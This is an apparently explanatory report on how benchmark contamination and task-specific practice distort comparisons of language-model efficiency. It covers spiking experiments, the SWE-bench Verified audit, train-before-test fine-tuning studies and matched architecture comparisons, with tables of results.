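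The comparison is misleading if the leaked questions are harder or easier than the others. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and without any leak a model would answer 20% of the 300 hardest correctly and 60% of the rest. Its true score is 48%. If all 300 hard questions leak and the model recalls every answer, it scores 72%. Dropping the leaked questions brings the score down to 60%, which is still 12 points too high.

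Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose to estimate what the model would have scored on the leaked questions. Their correction is

corrected score = average over all questions of [p × q + (1 − p) × y]

where p is the probability that the question leaked, q is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak, and y is 1 if the model did answer correctly and 0 if it didn't. To estimate p, a developer deliberately adds some test questions to the training data and learns how the model's predictions differ on them. Ten such examples were enough for simple methods, but estimating q took far more data.

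The group tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with known leaks. When a question appeared 64 or 256 times in the training data, simple detectors ranked it above a clean question at least 98% of the time. The figure fell to 66% to 79% with 16 copies and 52% to 56% with one copy, barely above the 50% expected by chance. So the method can correct for heavy leakage, but the detectors provide little information about questions that leaked once.

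### Writing new questions

Researchers can also write new questions to match an old benchmark. If a model does much worse on the new questions, it may have memorised the originals. This check works even when the leaked copies were reworded or translated.

GSM1k, the best-known twin test, contains new grade-school math problems written to resemble those in GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several model families showed a drop at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that leakage was at least part of the cause. Even the worst-affected families could solve many of the new problems.

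If the twin is harder than the original, even a model that never saw the original questions will score lower on the twin. Training on the test's format raises scores on both tests, so the twin can't detect it, and it can affect scores more than leakage does. Once the twin is published, its questions can leak too.

An easier option is to use questions that first appeared after training ended. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) cites Li and Flanigan's finding that language models do better on datasets released before their training data cutoff than on later ones. But the later datasets may simply be harder. A researcher testing two models can reduce this problem by comparing how much each model's score drops, since both face the same change in difficulty. The new questions must have appeared after every stage of both models' training, including fine-tuning, and must not reuse older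 material.

### How much a known leak raises scores

None of these searches measures how many points a given leak adds to a model's score. To measure that, researchers train models on data to which they have added a known number of copies of the test questions.

Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for splitting compute efficiently. They added questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training text and kept 10,000 other questions out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions with different numbers of copies (the paper gives both 32 and 36 for one level):

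| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the two largest. The effect of size was even clearer when every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, where four copies added 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 at 1.6 billion.

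Wei, Godbole and colleagues confirmed the effect of size in larger models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each inserted question. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies to memorise a question than the smaller one. In the 100-billion-token runs, even one copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the trivia test PopQA.

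Those tests mostly require a model to choose between given options. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied written answers instead in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to choose it, but it must get many tokens right to reproduce a memorised solution.

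When the group reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the gains disappeared. In the *Hubble* experiments, too, pretraining on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help models answer the originals. The studies that found gains from reworded and translated questions trained models that already had considerable ability, whereas Schaeffer's models could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak. Reworded leaks seem to matter more when they reach a capable model late in training, although none of these experiments varied ability and timing separately.

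### When longer training dilutes a leak

The number of leaked copies is a poor predictor of how much a score is inflated unless one also knows how much other text the model trained on. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points when the training run was twice the usual length. At 15 times the usual length, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect any effect.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found something similar when they retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model (about 1.5 billion parameters) on 210 billion tokens, seven times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model above. The two models also differ in architecture and training text, but longer training is probably the main reason for the gap.

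Part of the explanation is forgetting. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted all the copies early in one run and then continued with fresh text. After additional training five times the usual length, the model did no better on questions inserted 144 times than on clean ones. But when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, some of the advantage remained. Heavy filtering often forces developers to repeat their text, so it could also prolong the effect of leaked answers.

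Larger models need more fresh text to forget leaked test questions. The same group inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model had 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter version and needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget. Longer training therefore dilutes a leak when the number of tokens grows faster than the number of parameters. It helps less if the extra text contains more copies of the test.

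In the *Hubble* experiments, the finished model showed no memorisation of questions inserted only in the first quarter of training. Inserting questions only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than spreading the same number over the whole run. Leaks in mid-training or fine-tuning are therefore more worrying than early ones.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.5 on six reasoning benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. The model averaged 53.3 when fine-tuned instead on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests, and 61.2 when fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples. Leaking the tests therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

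### Converting inflation into a compute multiplier

The formula from the opening section, 10^(θ/b), uses the slope b, the number of points the score rises when compute increases tenfold. The scores without leaked copies in the Bordt table give a value for b. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Going from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters therefore raises compute about 166-fold, or 2.22 tenfold steps. The score without leaked copies rises by 9.8 points, so b is about 4.43.

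For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, four copies added 15.6 points on the leaked questions. If a share s of the test leaked this way, the overall score rises by 15.6 × s points, and the leak looks like a compute multiplier of

10^(15.6 × s/4.43)

The right-hand column uses the 1-point gain from the longer OLMo 2 run and assumes the same slope:

| Share of test questions leaked | 20 tokens per parameter | About 140 tokens per parameter |
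|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.6× | 1.03× |
| 10% | 2.2× | 1.05× |
| 100% | about 3,300× | 1.7× |

The 3,300× figure is far outside the range in which the formula works, since no clean model scored close to 67.6. The slope is also unusually shallow, because guessing alone would score about 37% on this mixture of tests. On a test where a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 10 points, the 10% leak would look like a gain of 1.4× instead of 2.2×, which is still large enough to be mistaken for a respectable improvement in architecture.

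With held-out loss, the multiplier may not exist. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to their uncontaminated models' loss on the MATH test set. When the training data included a single copy of the test set, almost all their models had a lower loss than the level at which that curve flattens out. According to the fit, an uncontaminated model could not reach that loss with any amount of compute.

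### When leakage distorts a comparison of architectures

A leak distorts a comparison only if it raises one model's score more than the other's. In points,

measured gap = true gap + (new model's gain from leakage − old model's gain from leakage)

Suppose 4% of the test questions leaked into the old model's training data and 10% into the new one's, with four copies of each leaked question and the short training runs from the table. The extra 6% would look like a compute multiplier of 1.6×. If both models saw the same copies and memorised them equally well, the gains from leakage would cancel.

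Training both models on identical data exposes them to the same leaked questions, but they may not memorise those questions equally. Bordt and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made a model forget leaked questions faster. Two model recipes with different weight decay could therefore retain different amounts of the leaked material. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same problem.

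Leakage can also hide a real improvement. Without leaked copies, the largest model in the Bordt table beat the smallest by almost 10 points. With 144 copies, both scored about 96.

Leakage also does not always favour newer models. Tests have had more time to spread across the web when developers collect data for newer models, but many of these models also train for much longer. Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the usual rule of about 20, which would heavily dilute any leaked questions it saw early in training.

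### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding problems. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is contamination.

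To test whether models had seen the problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix and wording from the description when given only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

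The other finding is that some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests demanded particular implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. These flaws lower scores even for models that have never seen the benchmark.

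The two problems can reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's later release notes. When the best scores are already around 80%, a few such problems can make up a large part of a new model's lead. An outsider who converted that lead into an equivalent amount of compute could easily mistake memorized answers for a gain in efficiency.

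Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

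## Giving every model the same task training before comparing scores

Two models that never trained on a test's actual questions can still differ in how much they trained on similar ones. Developers rarely disclose this training, so outsiders can't subtract its effect from a score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed fine-tuning every model on the same large set of practice material before running the test. Older models should then catch up if a newer model led because of its earlier practice, but stay behind if it led because of a better network.

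### Newer and older models before and after fine-tuning

The group collected 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but no separate fine-tuning. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and all had a published number of training tokens, so the researchers could calculate their training compute. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time began to mention instruction data in pretraining. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and, separately, on GSM8K:

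A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is accuracy and C is pretraining compute. The constant r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K, where the model has to write its own answer. The constant c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how steeply they rise after that. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

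That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. If a tenfold increase in compute added 20 points, these leads would look like compute multipliers of 2.3× and 9.0×.

For MMLU, the task training data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens). Each model trained on the data three times. The mathematics set, the larger of the two, came to 600 million tokens over the three passes, or 0.2% of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain the Pythia models.

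After fine-tuning, newer models scored 0.5 points lower than older ones on MMLU, and the difference was not statistically significant on either test. The gap closed mainly because the older models improved. Several that had scored at chance gained more than 10 points, while newer models improved little.

Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave the same pattern. Comparing models trained mainly on English with models trained on both English and Chinese did too. The bilingual models led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed both leads. The researchers also tested 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. The newer ones started with a smaller lead, which also disappeared after fine-tuning.

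### Recreating the gap in older models

To check their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model that had used at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute of the smallest newer model. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When the group then fine-tuned the copies and the originals on the same material, the gap closed.

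Each copy had the same architecture and pretraining as its original, so only practice could have caused the gap. The experiment shows that the method can remove an advantage that comes from practice, but not whether it would preserve one that comes from architecture.

The group also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and score. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models were trained on 64,000 task examples, accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. This is consistent with newer models resembling older ones that have had extra task training. But before that training, the classifier was only moderately accurate on MMLU even though newer models led by 7 points, so it would probably miss a smaller difference.

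### How question format affects the comparison

MMLU normally lists four options with letters, and the model has to pick a letter. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as its answer. The usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, are cloze evaluations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three tests both ways:

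| Test | Newer models' lead with lettered options | Newer models' lead with cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | Small, not significant |
| ARC Challenge | Large, similar to MMLU | Small, not significant |
| HellaSwag | Large, similar to MMLU | Small, not significant |

The questions and correct answers were the same in both columns. Newer models were therefore better at choosing between lettered options, but there is little sign that they knew more. Answering with a letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and small models often strongly prefer the letter A whatever the question.

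The result also makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation for most of the lead. A model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in the cloze version too, unless its memory depends on the exact layout.

After every model had trained on the multiple-choice practice set, the newer models' lead on the lettered versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag also disappeared. The researchers conclude that practice material has to match the task but does not have to closely resemble the test questions.

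The result of an architecture comparison on MMLU can depend on the prompt. Cloze scoring is better for finding out which model has learned more facts, and its scores also vary more smoothly with compute.

### How much measured progress disappears

Task training also changed how individual model families compared. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than both Pythia and Llama 2. Pythia's training data probably contained little material resembling the tests, while Qwen 1.5's included instruction data. After the same fine-tuning, scores for all three families followed nearly the same trend with compute. Across all 56 models, models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, where one model moved 21 places.

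Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the frontier, the best score any model had reached at each level of compute, for the older models and then for all models. They used the area between the two lines to summarize recent progress. Fine-tuning made that area about six times smaller.

The area combines points with the logarithm of compute, so a sixfold smaller area doesn't mean a sixfold smaller compute multiplier. If the slope stayed the same and the gap narrowed evenly, the exponent would shrink sixfold, and an apparent multiplier of 10× would become 10^(1/6), or about 1.5×. But fine-tuning also changed the slope, and a frontier depends on a few of the best models, so the sixfold figure is best read as a sign that much of the apparent progress came from task training.

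Practice also lowered the compute a model needed to score above chance on MMLU. Older models first did so at around 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold was about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 17 times lower, with no change to any architecture. A straight line also fit the relationship between score and log compute better, with R² (the share of variation that the line explains) rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

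### The assumptions behind the causal claim

To claim that practice caused the newer models' lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues need a model of what affects what. They assume that the date of training influences a model's compute, its amount of practice and its score. Compute can also influence practice, since a larger training set may contain more questions. Leaving out the noise terms, and with T for the amount of practice, their equations are

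T = g(C) + φ × N

A = f(C) + ψ × N + γ × T

Fine-tuning is meant to give every model the same amount of practice, t, so that γ × t is constant. A regression of the new scores on compute and date then gives ψ, the part of the lead that practice doesn't explain. The change in each model's score gives γ × φ, the part that practice does explain. The researchers estimate γ × φ at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and ψ at −0.4 and 0.0, respectively.

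Giving every model the same task training only works if practice eventually stops raising scores and the fine-tuning reaches that point. Otherwise, a model that had already practiced would still be ahead after every model received more. The group cites the closed gap between older and newer models as evidence that the fine-tuning was sufficient. That is reasonable, since newer models should have stayed ahead if there had been too little practice, but it relies on the same result that the method is meant to explain.

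They also assume that fine-tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing similar text into pretraining. Their main evidence is the classifier test. In the equations, γ is the same for every model, so a given amount of practice adds the same number of points whatever the architecture. A single γ can't describe two architectures if one learns more from practice than the other.

### Whether fine-tuning can hide a better architecture

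Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K. Suppose a new architecture learns arithmetic from half as much text as an old one. It would score higher on GSM8K after pretraining, but fine-tuning might then teach both models all the arithmetic they need, which would close the gap even though the new architecture was better.

The strongest reply is that models with more pretraining compute still scored much higher after fine-tuning. An architecture with a compute multiplier of 3× should act like a threefold increase in compute, so it should raise fine-tuned scores too. The cloze results also support this reply, because the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared there without any fine-tuning. GSM8K has no equivalent check, so the case is weaker for mathematics.

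Fine-tuning might also have harmed the newer models. Accuracy fell at first for Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two OLMo models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the learning rate for those models by a factor of ten. To check whether tuning had favoured older models, they then favoured the newer ones on MMLU, using each one's best result from five learning rates and leaving the older models as they were. The newer models went from 0.5 points behind the older ones to 0.5 points ahead, a difference that was still not significant.

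On five other benchmarks, the same fine-tuning did not always close the gap. The researchers reused their two practice sets without adapting them. The middle column shows the newer models' original lead as a share of the difference between the best and worst models:

| Test | Original lead | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 14.5% | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
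| MuSR (reasoning problems) | 12.1% | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 9.7% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 13.7% | 2.4 points, significant |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 10.0% | More than 1 point, significant |

The maintainers of a public leaderboard picked GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought models were unlikely to have seen the questions. Newer models still led on both, but the lead vanished once every model had the same task training. Keeping a test's questions secret therefore doesn't prevent differences in task training from affecting the scores.

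The researchers suspect that the practice material caused the two remaining gaps. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, so models had little practice at answering with the letters E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the lead was no longer significant, but it had only fallen from 2.4 to 1.6 points. The mathematics set also contained less equation formatting than MATH does, but the researchers did not test whether that mattered. Some of the remaining lead on both tests could be real progress.

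### What a non-significant difference leaves open

A non-significant θ doesn't rule out a useful difference. The standard errors from the causal analysis, 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K, give a rough idea of how large it could be. The last two rows convert the upper end of each interval into a compute multiplier, using assumed slopes:

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lead that practice does not explain | −0.4 points | 0.0 points |
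| Approximate 95% interval | −2.2 to 1.4 | −6.3 to 6.3 |
| Upper end, if tenfold compute adds 10 points | 1.4× | 4.3× |
| Upper end, if tenfold compute adds 20 points | 1.2× | 2.1× |

Under these assumptions, the MMLU result rules out a large improvement in efficiency, but the GSM8K result doesn't rule out a doubling. The equation also allows only one θ for all levels of compute, so the gain from a method that helped only large models would be diluted in the average. The largest of the newer models had 20 billion parameters, which leaves little chance of detecting a gain that appears only in very large models.

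All 56 models in the study are dense Transformers that differ only in details such as normalization and the exact form of attention, so fine-tuning could not reveal or hide the effect of a major architectural change. The result is good evidence that practice explains most of the lead these newer Transformers had on two popular tests, but it provides almost no evidence about mixture-of-experts models or recurrent designs.

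### Smaller models trained on more text

Equal compute totals can also hide differences in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 per parameter, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Both used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that they performed about equally well.

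Llama 2 70B is near the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B is far above it. Training the smaller model for so long made sense because it is much cheaper to run. But by the usual scaling laws, it should have been somewhat worse than a larger model trained with the same compute. If it did equally well, something else must have made up the difference, such as better training text, a better model recipe, or earlier practice on the test tasks that fine-tuning didn't fully equalise.

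The researchers call this "noteworthy", but their regression doesn't adjust for it. Its only measure of scale is total compute, so a θ of zero can hide a real efficiency gain that developers used to make newer models smaller. This might help explain why the adjusted scores showed no sign of better training data, even though Li and colleagues found in controlled experiments that filtering alone could save a good deal of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest another explanation: filtered datasets may do well largely because they contain more material resembling the tests. Li and colleagues did use instruction data as examples of good text.

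One way to separate these explanations would be to add tokens per parameter to the regression. But developers now tend to train small models on many tokens, so the ratio rises with the date, and 56 models may be too few to separate the effects of the ratio and the date. Comparing pairs of models with similar ratios would be cleaner but would leave even fewer models.

### Ranking models after fine-tuning

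In a larger follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether giving models the same task training also makes different benchmarks agree about which models are best. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on the training questions of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

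The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of practice, raised the average only to 0.61.

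Model rankings after fine-tuning also agreed better with held-out loss. The group measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, forum questions and paper abstracts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. The average τ between these rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 with fine-tuning. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.78. This suggests that fine-tuning reveals existing differences rather than creating new ones.

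Most of this agreement may simply reflect scale, however. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any sensible test should rank the largest above the smallest. The group's results for models of similar size are more relevant to efficiency:

| Parameters | Average τ before fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
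| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank only 64% of model pairs the same way, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues rightly say this is to be expected, since grouping models by size removes the main difference between them. But people who compare architectures want to know which of two similar-sized models is better, and a single benchmark is still unreliable for this after fine-tuning. Agreement was also low (0.30) within the Yi family, whose models all used similar amounts of compute.

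The choice of benchmarks probably made the results look a little tidier too. The researchers dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. When a model didn't improve on one of the remaining benchmarks, they used its score from before fine-tuning.

### Reasoning models and the choice of practice data

The newest of the 56 models in the original study dates from June 2024, and all 61 in the follow-up came out before 2025. Developers have since made much more use of synthetic text and mid-training, and have often trained models to reason at length. The share of a new model's lead that comes from training on the test task could be larger or smaller now. The method also requires access to a model's parameters or a way to fine-tune it, and some commercial developers offer neither.

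Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, included some models from 2025. They were concerned that the choice of practice material can decide the result. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a 500-question version of MATH varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

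1. Train the model on a single question with a known answer, to teach it the format.
2. Have it answer each test question 32 times, without showing it the correct answers.
3. Reward the answers that match the most common one, and repeat.

Changing the single question in the first step changed the final score by less than 1 point. Although the model trains on the test's own questions, it sees the correct answer only for the first example. In a check with half the MATH questions held back, models scored almost as well on the unseen half.

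The pair used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared once every model had received the same task training. One version, trained on text from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. This is some reassurance about the method, since it shows that the shared training doesn't erase every difference.

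The size of the drop is less certain, because the "before" scores came from other groups' papers and the "after" scores came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. In one comparison of Llama models with 3 billion parameters, the base model's score on MATH rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while the reasoning version's fell from 50.0 to 46.3. That fall may come from different test conditions, but the gap narrowed mostly because the base model improved.

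Unfamiliar formats also held back models from 2025. On a test of medical diagnosis from patient records, Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9% before task training, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were roughly as accurate as human doctors.

These results show that a comparison between a 2025 model and an older one can still measure practice on the task. They don't bear directly on architecture, because the reasoning models share an architecture and a pretraining run with their base models, and the diagnosis test did not compare models at equal compute.

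### Running the comparison

The same approach can check a claim that a new model is more efficient than an old one:

1. **Choose practice material.** It should match the test's format, including the number of options and the way answers are written, and contain none of the test questions. Use at least two different sources, since the result can depend on the source.
2. **Tune both models equally.** Give each the same search over learning rates, and choose the best setting on validation questions instead of the test.
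3. **Train until practice stops helping.** Score both models at several points during fine-tuning, and continue until neither the scores nor the gap between them is still changing.
4. **Test the method on known cases.** Give one copy of a model extra practice in advance and check that the common fine-tuning removes its lead. Then take a small and a large model from the same family and check that the large one stays ahead. If it doesn't, the fine-tuning would probably hide a better architecture too.
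5. **Convert the remaining gap.** Estimate the slope from fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes it, and report an interval for the compute multiplier.
6. **Compare without fine-tuning.** Use cloze scoring where the test allows it, and measure loss on text written after both models were trained.

Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, compared with about 400 hours for testing. On GSM8K with a small Qwen3 model, Wang and Heckel found that evaluation took 32 times as long with conventional fine-tuning and 6.6 times as long with their method. Their method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct answers can look completely different and a majority vote means little.

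Several signs suggest that a comparison has failed:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A model's score falls after fine-tuning | The learning rate is too high, or the model is forgetting what it knew |
| The gap is still narrowing when training stops | There was too little practice |
| The gap closes with one practice set but not another | The material suits one model better, or doesn't match the test |
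| Models with very different compute end up with the same score | The test is too easy, or fine-tuning has hidden real differences |
| A model gives nearly the same answer to every question | Training has collapsed |

The last of these happened when Wang and Heckel skipped the first step of their method on the diagnosis test. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because it earned the reward whenever its answers matched each other.

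## Comparing architectures trained on the same data

Giving trained models the same additional training reduces the effect of differences in their original training data. Training two architectures from scratch on the same text removes those differences. If one model then does better, the cause is its architecture or how the researchers trained and tuned it.

### How a matched comparison works

To compare two architectures, researchers would ideally take these steps:

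1. Fix the training text, its order and the tokenizer.
2. Count the operations each model actually performs. The formula 6 × N × D leaves out part of the work in attention layers and can be inaccurate for recurrent ones.
3. Search for the best learning rate and other settings separately for each architecture, with the same number of trials.
4. Train both at several compute budgets.
5. Measure loss on text that neither model trained on, and read the compute multiplier off the two curves.

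Held-out loss is a fair measure here because both models trained on the same text, so neither's training data gives it an advantage on the evaluation text. Results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the model with lower loss should usually score better on benchmarks too.

The result still depends on the dataset. One architecture could do better on web pages and another on code, so it helps to measure loss on several kinds of text.

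### Small changes to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues followed most of these steps to study changes that developers made between 2012 and 2023. They trained every model on samples of C4, a filtered web crawl, with GPT-2's tokenizer. They counted operations with a profiler, a program that records what the code does, and tuned the learning rate of each main design with equal effort. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million.

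To measure individual changes, they swapped one part at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
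| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. The group reversed four of the changes at once to build a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55× more efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33×. This gap accounts for nearly all of the earlier discrepancy between 21.7× and 7.9× for the whole step from the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than in its original setting.

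Even the 1.33× figure depends on the estimation method. It comes from curves fitted to many runs, and using individual training curves instead gives 2.7×. The same change in method reduces the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer from 7.9× to 5.9×.

Several of the paper's figures changed between its first version and the current one:

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
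| All changes from the LSTM together | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| The same changes measured separately and multiplied | 16.66× | 21.7× |
| Transformer's lead over the LSTM at a harder loss target | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain by 2023, extrapolated to the largest models | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of that gain from two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Part of the 22,000× estimate left unexplained | 3.2× | 6.5× |

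The measured gains rose a little, while the extrapolated total fell by half.

### Extrapolating to large models

The two scale-dependent changes are the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The older rule, from researchers at OpenAI, put too much of any extra compute into parameters. The newer one, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, increases both at the same rate. Only the switch to Transformers is a change in architecture. In the first version of the paper, it contributed a 725× efficiency gain by 2023, and the new rule contributed 3.7×.

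The 88% is a share of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the two changes together multiply efficiency by about 1,270, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6. That 2.6× is close to the product of the 1.33× from the Transformer experiments and the 2× that the group took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models.

To see why the Transformer's lead grows, suppose that the part of the loss that scale can remove falls as a × C^(−p) for the LSTM and b × C^(−q) for the Transformer. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

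multiplier = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the Transformer's training compute. If p and q are equal, the last term disappears and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the multiplier grows as a power of compute.

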